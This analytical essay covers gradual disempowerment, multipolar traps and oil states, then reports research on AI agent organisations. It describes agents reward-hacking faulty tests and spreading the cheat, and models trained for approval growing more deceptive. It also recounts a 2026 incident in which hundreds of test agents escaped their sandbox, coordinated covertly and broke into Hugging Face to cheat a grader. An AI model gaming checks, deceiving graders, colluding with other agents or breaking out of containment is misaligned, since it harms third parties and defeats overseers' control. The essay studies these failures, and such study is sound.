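The Paris Call cannot show which of these is true. A company that feels trapped would sign, but so might one that wants good publicity and knows it gives up little by signing. Refusing to sign is just as ambiguous, since a company may dislike the wording or doubt that its rivals will comply. The declaration says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, which fits a trap. A binding offer with inspections would be a better test, because a company that wanted to slow down would have little reason to refuse it.

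### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

If the race is like the lake, replacing a reckless chief executive with a careful one will not help much, because the new one will face the same rivals. The companies need a rule that makes hurrying unprofitable for all of them. If they are in a coordination game, they need less punishment and more inspection, since each will be careful once it can see that the others are. If they do not believe in the danger, better evidence might change their minds. Otherwise, the people at risk will have to impose limits through law.

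A company that works to defeat such laws is a different problem, because its goals and leaders do matter, and so do rules about lobbying. Someone who mistakes this for a trap will keep offering agreements to an opponent that doesn't want one. Mistaking a trap for an opponent leads to attacking one company after another without changing the incentives. Critch thinks that changing what agents want and reducing the pressure on them are both useful, and probably both necessary.

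The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect only once countries responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. It then restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a company could no longer gain much by moving to a country without the rules. An AI agreement on the same model would need the United States and China, where most of the leading laboratories are, and neither has signed the Paris Call.

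## Why human participation keeps these systems partly aligned

Fines, treaties and laws on lobbying depend on people being able to change the rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people can do this largely because states, firms and cultures need them. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, a firm needs workers and customers, and an idea needs people to pass it on. If AI takes over these roles, people could gradually lose their influence even if no AI tries to seize power.

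The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
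5. Losing influence over one system makes it easier to lose influence over the others.
6. If people lose influence over all of them, they may end up unable to command resources, or even to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want, so a fairly aligned economy can still do a lot of harm. They call influence explicit when people exert it on purpose, and implicit when it comes from being needed. A government that lets its schools decay may lose the next election, but even a dictator who does this will eventually run short of engineers and tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

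### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and according to Kulveit and colleagues, about 60% of the country's output has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People can buy coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas work for wages, and they have the money because other firms need their work. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and their influence over what firms produce. They also can't strike against a firm that has no workers, and firms can easily ignore a boycott by people with little money.

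As in Critch's story of the production web, firms that insist on close human oversight may lose business to those that let AI make faster and cheaper decisions. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but not for software. And if students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

People will probably work with AI before they compete against it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, suggests that teams of people and AI could take work from people working without AI, even if the teams' output reflects human values less well. Employment figures would not show this loss, because people would still have the jobs.

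Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People are relatively disempowered if, for example, their total income doubles while the whole economy grows tenfold. They can buy twice as many phones, but their share of the economy has fallen by four-fifths. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI-run firms outbid people for things in fixed supply, such as land, until some people cannot afford to live.

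### Culture

Harmful ideas have so far needed living people to carry them. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members gave up sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America and have since dwindled to a handful. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence limits the damage an ideology can do, since one that ruins its believers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas, an ideology could outlast the people it harms. AI could also test thousands of versions of a message before people learned to resist any of them.

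An early example of behavior spreading from one AI to another is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney and journalists wrote about it, so companies trained later models on this text. A few lines of prompting could then make Llama 3.1, another company's model, behave in much the same way. Sydney did little harm and people did most of the spreading, so the case shows only that a pattern can pass between AIs through human culture.

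*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and calls culture the entry point for the whole process, because culture is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence that this is already happening, it says recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections. But its only citation for this is a work from 2014, which is too early to show what such algorithms did to later elections.

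### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and apply the law. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. An army of obedient machines would not have refused. AI surveillance might also let a government stop protests before they start.

Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue under these conditions but matter less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Rivalry between countries would push governments to rely on AI, since a state that kept people in charge of its defence could fall behind one that did not.

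### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that connections between systems can do harm, although people often expect them to let one system correct another, as when a state regulates a market. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence both governments and public attitudes to smoking.

A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Letting the state police AI-made culture would give it power over what voters believe. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit compares some of the answers he has heard to a shell game.

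Some remedies may still work, because systems that can damage one another can also repair one another, and these systems start out fairly aligned. The argument therefore needs a further reason to expect the damage to outweigh the repair. That reason is that AI reduces the need for people in all three systems at once.

### Evidence from oil states

Governments that live off oil, which political scientists call rentier states, are the closest thing to a test because they can pay their bills without taxing most of their citizens. In theory, a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low and public spending high, so that fewer people demand a say, and can pay soldiers well enough to suppress those who do.

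In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined data from 1800 to 2006 and found no sign that oil keeps countries from becoming democratic. In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the data and found that oil has had this effect, but only since about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then took over the industry, and their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974, according to one study that Andersen and Ross cite.

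Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries that produced less than $100 of oil per person a year became democratic at more than twice the rate of those that produced more. When Andersen and Ross raised the dividing line to $500, the difference was fivefold. They explain that Haber and Menaldo missed this by comparing oil countries mainly with their own past. Oil countries had become slightly more democratic, but countries without oil had changed much more.

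The estimated effect is not large. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984.

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied the reverse case, 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Their model is

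Y_ct = α_c + γ_t + Σ β_R D_ctR + ε_ct, where R runs from 10 years before the peak to 20 years after it, excluding the year just before the peak.

Y_ct is the democracy score of country c in year t, from 0 to 1. The term α_c accounts for the country's usual score, and γ_t for anything that affected all the countries that year, such as the end of the Cold War. D_ctR is 1 if the country is R years from its peak and 0 otherwise, and ε_ct is what the model doesn't explain. The coefficient β_R is the change in the score since the year before the peak.

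After 15 years the average rise was about 9 percentage points. It was about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980, and about 20 in the larger producers among them, though there were only six of those. Government revenue fell, while protests for democracy and competitive elections became more common, as the theory predicts. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

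Other researchers are less sure. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of earlier studies and found a negative link that varied considerably between regions and institutions. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, see no consensus that oil harms democracy in general, but substantial evidence that it stabilises authoritarian rule. In *Ballots over Barrels*, they also study Guyana, which discovered huge offshore reserves in 2015, and conclude that oil has not transformed its politics in the way the theory suggests.

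Andersen and Ross cite research finding that oil helps dictatorships survive but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Norway, for example, produces oil and still holds free elections. The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise than Kulveit and colleagues need. States that can do without their citizens' money are slower to give them power, but do not usually take away power that citizens already have.

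Oil states still need human soldiers, police and clerks, so AI may affect democracy more than oil has if it replaces those people too. But AI profits go first to private companies. Oil profits did too before the 1970s, and oil had no clear effect on democracy then. A state might come to resemble an oil state only once it lived off taxes on AI companies.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who largely supports the argument, doubts that taxes are the crucial link. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he suggests that ordinary people already have little influence, and that it comes from what they could do if a government ignored them, such as strike, rebel or vote. If he is right, automating the police would reduce that influence more than automating accountants' jobs would.

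### Alexander's economy without people

Alexander's 2016 post *Ascended Economy?*, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, gives an earlier and stranger version of the economic argument. It starts with a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. The firm's inventor wants to help humanity, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its customers want to drive their children to football. The firm then replaces the inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, each time because this is more profitable. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms. The economy keeps growing, but nobody benefits.

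Two firms could be enough for such a loop, one turning steel into mining robots and the other using the robots to produce steel. Suppose each robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for 12 tonnes of steel before it wears out. If the firms put all their steel into new robots, they grow by a fifth with each generation and are about six times as large after ten generations, without selling anything to a person.

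Alexander raises the main objection himself. The first firms exist to sell things to people, the next ones exist to supply those firms, and so on. Every firm should therefore ultimately serve people. People also own the first firms, which makes them the ultimate owners. Investors have no obvious reason to fund a loop of firms that never returns any money.

He thinks it could still happen by accident. If there are a hundred layers of firms between a mine and a human customer, and each serves the next layer slightly imperfectly, the mine may end up doing something no customer wants. If each layer passed on 99% of what the customer wanted, about 37% would be left after a hundred layers (0.99¹⁰⁰). But this assumes that the errors add up and nobody corrects them, whereas a mine that produced the wrong metal would soon lose its buyers.

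Alexander doesn't expect this future, since he thinks superintelligence would transform the world before anyone could build a whole economy around it. His more practical worry is control, because even human-run companies look for loopholes, and an automated company might be much better at finding them.

### Whether people could keep control through ownership and votes

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that if neither people nor AI systems earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could invest the money for them, and if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages. Davidson also argues that people with money would still decide which culture succeeds, because they would pay for it.

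Davidson accepts that most people might lose power, since a small minority owns most capital. The two sides disagree about whether the owners, executives and officials at the top would lose it too. He thinks that outcome is about ten times less likely, if developers can make AI do what people want, than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. So for someone who owns little, the disagreement is mainly about who would take over.

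Kulveit replied that people can formally own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what happens to it. He added that culture shapes what people want, so whoever produces it also influences customers. Another participant objected that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Parliament's side had to fight a civil war and behead Charles I. The history of the monarchy fits a violent struggle for power at least as well as it fits a gradual loss that nobody notices.

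Property also depends on a state that protects it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from invested oil money since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. Residents with jobs could absorb a loss that people living entirely on such payments could not.

AI might instead help people keep their influence. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI that represents their political interests, and that leaders with truthful AI advisers would see the danger coming. He also thinks handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing AI delegates. Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would serve. If it served the president personally, the result would be close to a dictatorship. He expects it to serve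 the institution instead, with people approving its decisions as a formality.

One of Davidson's co-authors added that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power after which their AI takes over. Each leader who accepted would pressure the others to do the same or fall behind. Davidson replied that so few people would be in charge that they could probably agree to refuse such bargains.

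A more familiar objection is that past automation made people richer on the whole. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move to other work. Someone using a calculator still had to know what to calculate. Their reply depends on AI becoming better and cheaper than people at nearly everything, including work in which customers may prefer a person, such as nursing.

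*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that the account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People have organised against technologies they disliked, and Jedlička expects serious social conflict over AI, which could redirect or reverse its spread. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but they give more attention to why resistance might fail. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months and won limits on studios' use of AI. This supports Jedlička, but it also fits the original argument, because the studios still needed writers when the strike succeeded.

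*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique from 2026, questions whether institutions serve people as well as Kulveit and colleagues assume. If they don't, the corrective feedback that AI is supposed to weaken may already be weak. People would then have less to lose, but also less chance of stopping gradual disempowerment.

### What would count for and against the argument

The share of income that goes to workers is an obvious figure to watch because it should fall if firms need people less, but it can also fall for other reasons. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as remarkably stable, yet it dropped markedly between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before companies could buy useful language models.

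Employment figures are just as hard to interpret. A drop in office jobs might mean that AI has taken over the work, or that employers overhired in a boom and have stopped replacing people who leave. Counting the firms that use AI is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because a firm may count as a user whether AI runs its warehouse or drafts a few emails.

These figures are mainly evidence about whether firms need people less. Other measurements are needed to tell whether people lose influence as a result. Kulveit and colleagues propose some, such as how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised.

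| What to measure | Would support the argument | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' share of income | Keeps falling, fastest where firms use AI most | Recovers while AI use spreads |
| Who receives the profits from AI | A shrinking group, or firms that no person directs | Most households, through shares, pensions or public payments |
| Corporate decisions made by AI | Owners object but cannot reverse them | Owners reverse them when they object |
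| Laws and public spending | Follow voters' wishes less where governments rely less on taxing wages | Follow voters' wishes as closely as before |

Rising wages would be weak evidence for or against the argument. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow while AI makes the remaining workers more productive, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. The last row of the table gives a better test. Political scientists already compare what voters say they want with what governments do. If some democracies come to get most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies and still follow their voters' wishes as closely as before, the third step of the argument is probably wrong.

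## Collectives made of AI agents

Companies that use AI in place of staff often use a team of AI agents. The industry uses "AI agent" to mean a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running code, over many steps. Several agents that work on one task in different roles form an AI organisation. Experimenters can use AI organisations to test explanations of how human organisations go wrong, because they can start the same model hundreds of times and change a single sentence in its instructions. They can't rerun a real company such as Wells Fargo with one rule changed.

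### A consultancy without people

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a published specification of how they should behave. In tests on 12 tasks, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that teams of these models followed the specification less well than a single model did, even though team members can catch one another's mistakes.

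Ten of the tasks took place in a simulated consultancy, where a client asked for a plan, such as one to raise a regional bank's profits. The researchers based each task on conduct that an American federal agency had penalised. Countrywide Financial, for example, settled for $335 million over discriminatory lending that had raised its profits. Agents playing managers, specialists and interns emailed one another until one of them wrote the proposal. For comparison, a single agent received the list of roles and had to imagine the discussion. Another AI model then scored each proposal for business value and for how well it followed Claude's specification (the "ethics score").

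A software team with a project manager and several programmers worked on the other two tasks. The first was to build a news recommender that maximized views, using data in which false articles tended to be more popular. The second was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. The researchers scored the results by running the software and counting the false articles it recommended or the cases of sepsis it missed.

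With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations on average did better on business goals and worse on ethics than single agents. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale, partly because they refused more often and a refusal got a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also preferred the single agents' ethics, by 0.72 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

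Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and proposed two causes. One is that dividing a task also divides the moral problem among the agents, whereas a single agent sees all of it. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents that only had to produce a financial projection or run a web search usually did not. In the news task, 30 of 50 single agents added fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of 50 teams relied on a language model's predictions alone.

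The other proposed cause is that agents failed to correct one another. In the consultancy, some agents ignored colleagues who objected and then stopped emailing them, so the objections rarely reached the final proposal. In one run of the news task, a programmer wrote a script that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had designed a more balanced system but approved the script.

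This explanation fits the transcripts, but reading them cannot show how much each cause contributed. The researchers found that adding more review alone did not close the gap. They also tried 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents and found that the gap hardly depended on the arrangement.

Changing the model made much more difference. The table gives the organisations' disadvantage on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

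| Task | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommender | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In the news task, Opus 4.5 improved single agents and teams by the same amount, so the gap between them remained. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no general gap. This is only weak evidence that their teams were well behaved, because GPT-4.1 scored badly on ethics even as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini often could not send emails in the right format. The gap is therefore a fault of some models in some tasks, and better training can sometimes remove it.

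### How cheating spreads between agents

Wells Fargo employees who faked accounts got credit for them, and their colleagues could see that it worked. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studies the equivalent among AI agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how someone checks the work.

Each agent had to write a program and run it against a set of tests, one of which was wrong. Suppose the program should add two numbers, and the faulty test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program would fail this test, but an agent could cheat by writing a program that returns 5 for 2 + 2 and adds correctly otherwise. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

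Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When the Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether each submission was accepted. The figures below come from several experiments with Luna, so only the large differences matter.

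| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An unmarked cheat, and a teammate's warning | 20% |

In one experiment, a third of the agents cheated in the first round, although nobody had planted a cheat and the record held nothing to copy yet. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone with the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams without it.

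A cheat in the record may spread because it seems to be permitted or because it shows agents how to pass. Agents copied the same code more often when it was marked as accepted, which supports the first explanation. But many also copied code that a reviewer had rejected. This supports the second explanation, since no honest program could pass the faulty test. Agents can therefore still learn how to cheat from rejected code if they can read it.

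The habit of cheating mostly stayed within a conversation. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem with an empty record cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen nothing. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see six neighbours' previous work. One agent in each network was set to cheat in every round, and 64 were set to be honest. On one programming problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

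Copying can't explain all of this cheating. In the first of those rounds, about 21 of the 191 remaining agents (11%) cheated, but only six agents in each network could see the planted cheat. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty. This suggests that seeing honest attempts fail led the others to cheat. Agents that meet the same obstacle may find the same way around it without copying one another. On a second problem, no agents in the networks cheated.

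The effect also varied by model. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, from 17% to 58%, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, so the experiments do not show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

### Models trained to win an audience

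Holmström and Milgrom's model of pay predicts that employees will neglect whatever their employer does not measure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained AI models to win approval and then checked whether their honesty, which the training did not measure, had declined.

The researchers used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product. Twenty simulated customers, all played by a version of GPT-4o, chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the winning pitch. They repeated this for 1,024 products, and did the same with campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

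The trained models won more often. Qwen's posts, for instance, beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time. A larger model then checked messages about new products, candidates and stories for false or harmful content. The table shows the share it flagged before and after the second version of the training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
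| Populist campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| False campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Posts that encourage harmful behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| False news posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

A trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. In another example, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Most problems became more common even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Llama's news posts, however, became more accurate.

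The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of news posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Some of the other headline figures pair results from different models. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the version of Llama that made this gain became only 5.7% more deceptive. The 14% rise came from the version trained on customers' comments, whose sales grew slightly less.

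The gain in sales seems real. When people compared pitches from this second version of Llama with the untrained model's, they chose the trained model's 520 times out of 925, or 56%. But deception can explain very little of this gain of about six points. Misleading pitches became more common by about a third of a percentage point, so they would account for only a small part of the gain even if every extra one made a sale. Unless the checking model missed many subtler exaggerations, a seller could discard the misleading pitches and keep nearly all the benefit.

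El and Zou took the name from Alexander's essay, but their experiment does not contain a multipolar trap, because no seller has to copy a dishonest rival. It is closer to selection, since the training reinforces whatever the audience prefers, true or not. To show a trap, an experimenter would need to let honest and dishonest sellers compete and see whether the honest ones had to change or fail.

### Characters that people and chatbots carry together

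Many collectives will include both people and AI. *Ontology for AI Cults and Cyborg Egregores* extends Kulveit's account of egregores to such collectives. A cyborg memeplex is a group of ideas that depends substantially on AI systems to spread, for example through prompts and styles of conversation that users pass on. A cyborg egregore is the agent that such a memeplex may produce, which runs partly on human minds and partly on AI.

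In 2025 some users of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, came to believe that their chatbot had become a distinct character with a name and a mission. Some published prompts that let others create a similar character. When OpenAI replaced the model that August, many users protested, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers.

Kulveit thinks a model could one day want to survive and recruit people to defend it, but that this is mostly not what happened with GPT-4o. One model can play many characters, and he doubts that GPT-4o was strategically shaping them. Selection is enough to explain how the characters spread and why the surviving ones look as though they had tried to survive. If a thousand users each meet a different character, those that inspire affection will lead more people to publish prompts and demand the model's return, and the rest will disappear when their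 conversations end.

Kulveit suggests that cyborg egregores are unusual because they can harm one kind of host while helping another. An AI character might take up a user's evenings while making the model that runs it more popular. A reader replied that older egregores might do this too, since a religion could exhaust its followers while multiplying its churches and holy books. The reply weakens the claim that this is new, although an AI character, unlike a church, can answer a follower's doubts at any hour.

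### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had asked them to. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that an autonomous system of agents got into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents they were, but five days later OpenAI disclosed that they were its own.

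OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with weaker safeguards than it uses for customers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another. Some of their tasks may have been impossible, since none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck found they could leave notes in a shared software store, and other agents replied. The agents used this improvised message board to pool discoveries, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for ways to cheat on the test.

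Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Early news reports had described a single agent, as Cameron (2026) did in July in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. By late August, the Washington Examiner (2026) had published *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. We cannot tell from these counts whether the 700 agents together also formed a single agent.

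Commentators disagreed about how significant the incident was. The security researcher Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, urged colleagues to put it in perspective, while Platformer complained in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge its implications. An AI-assisted essay in the newsletter Contraptions describes the two extremes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a civilisation with leaders, inheritance and sacrifice. The neuroscientist Anil Seth objected to attributing feelings such as frustration and excitement to them. The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf argued that talk of rogue AI hides an ordinary failure, in which a company gave very persistent agents badly specified goals and put them in badly secured systems.

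OpenAI's account supports much of Khlaaf's criticism. Monitors that the company already used elsewhere were not running on this test, and OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This explains how the agents got out, but they may still have acted as a group.

Contraptions separates three kinds of autonomy. The agents clearly planned for themselves, and to some extent they organised themselves, but there is no evidence that they invented a final goal. They were trying to pass a test, much as Wells Fargo's employees were trying to meet a sales target.

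### Whether the swarm was an agent

The tests that separate a bank from a polluted lake also apply here. The swarm, as some of the agents called it, recruited members. During the height of the attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator.

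The swarm also had a shared but false picture of its situation. Many agents already had the answers they needed but believed that a grader would read their records and fail them for cheating, when OpenAI's grader checked only the answer. Someone who knew the real rules would have expected the agents to stop, but anyone who had read the message board could have predicted that they would carry on. An observer can likewise use a firm's minutes to predict what it will do, even when the minutes are false.

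An individualist can reply that each agent had read the same messages and held the same belief, so attributing a separate belief to the swarm explains nothing more. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the others, which is better evidence of a collective agent. An observer who considered only each agent's task would have predicted the opposite. Kulveit might call these agents possessed. But the recruiters looked for agents with little time left and told at least one that it had no score to lose, so the sacrifice may have been small.

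Other evidence counts against the swarm being a single agent. In early July, before the attack, OpenAI rebuilt the software store, which wiped an earlier message board. Agents built a new one within days, but they were running in a fresh round of tests and the old board's contents were gone. OpenAI believes the habit came from training in which it had let some agents work together. It also found that unauthorised communication had become more common over one training run. The agents therefore probably rebuilt the board because of a disposition of the model, not a plan of the swarm, although the rebuilding looks like a collective finding new means when blocked.

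The swarm was also bad at replacing its members, whereas a bank that loses its managers appoints new ones. Activity declined from 12 July, by which time the central coordinators' runs had ended and the attack had produced little of use. Agents also got in one another's way, and some refused to take part, one calling the attack "clearly unethical". Another had stopped because it doubted that the attack was allowed, but went ahead when a fellow agent with no authority to give permission posted "GO" with a deadline.

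Even these descriptions are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they warn that it may have made the swarm look more impressive and better coordinated than it was.

On this evidence, the swarm was at most a weak and short-lived agent. Researchers could test this further with an experiment in the style of Vaid. They would run a similar group of agents in a properly sealed system and post one message on the agents' board, correctly stating that the grader checks only the answer. If hundreds of agents then stopped trying to deceive the grader, the shared belief had been directing them. If each agent kept looking for its own way to cheat, the swarm would be better described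 as 700 separate agents.

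## What states and firms can and cannot show about advanced AI

The agents that broke into Hugging Face behaved like an organisation in some ways, and people often use likenesses of this kind to draw conclusions about AI in general. Four of these conclusions are common:

1. The fear of AI is really a fear of capitalism.
2. Large AI models are social technologies, like markets and bureaucracies, and not agents in the making.
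3. People have survived states and firms, so they can govern AI as they governed those.
4. Making an AI do what its developers want is not enough, because firms and states will direct it.

The comparison supports the last of these much better than the other three.

### Whether the fear of AI is a fear of capitalism

In 2017 Elon Musk gave the example of an AI that has the sole task of picking strawberries and, as it improves itself, covers the Earth in strawberry fields. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that technologists find this story believable because they already know companies like that. Every technology start-up, he wrote, wants to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly.

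Chiang's strawberry-picking AI lacks insight, the ability to recognise patterns in one's own behaviour. It never evaluates whether its plan is a good idea, which most adults can do. Corporations lack insight too, because the market does not reward the people who run them for questioning their plans. Chiang considered whether technology companies were spreading fear of AI to distract people from the companies' conduct. He rejected this because Mark Zuckerberg, who had good reason to want such a distraction, was complacent about AI. Chiang thought that the fear was sincere but did not reflect a real threat, and that billionaires assumed a superintelligent AI would stop at nothing because that was their own attitude.

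Alexander's reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), accepted the resemblance between firms and superintelligent AI. Facebook's employees know that its users value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander denied that the resemblance made AI any safer. Fusion power stations would resemble stars, but that doesn't mean nobody will ever build one. He also showed how easy it is to accuse people of projection. One could equally claim that physicists believe in stars that swallow everything around them because Einstein was a superstar whose fame drew money away from the humanities. He added that the theory of AI risk came from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and that Silicon Valley took it up later.

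If Chiang is right that billionaires would fear AI whether or not it was dangerous, their fear is no evidence either way. Someone who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% before hearing of their fear should still put it at 10% afterwards.

Several of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and used AI only to introduce the subject. This is true of most of the essay, but Chiang does dismiss the threat from AI. One of his reasons is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that it could just as well mean a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems. A reader answered that an AI that cared only about theorems would still want more matter to think with, including the matter in people. Another pointed out that a harmless AI in one laboratory does not prevent a dangerous one in another.

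Chiang's own account of corporations is evidence against his further expectation that a really intelligent machine will have insight. If thousands of people with insight can make up a company that acts without any, then a system can be very capable and still not question its goal. Finally, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need a body, so they were not held back by the limit Chiang noted in the best AI of 2017, which could play Go but could not walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs.

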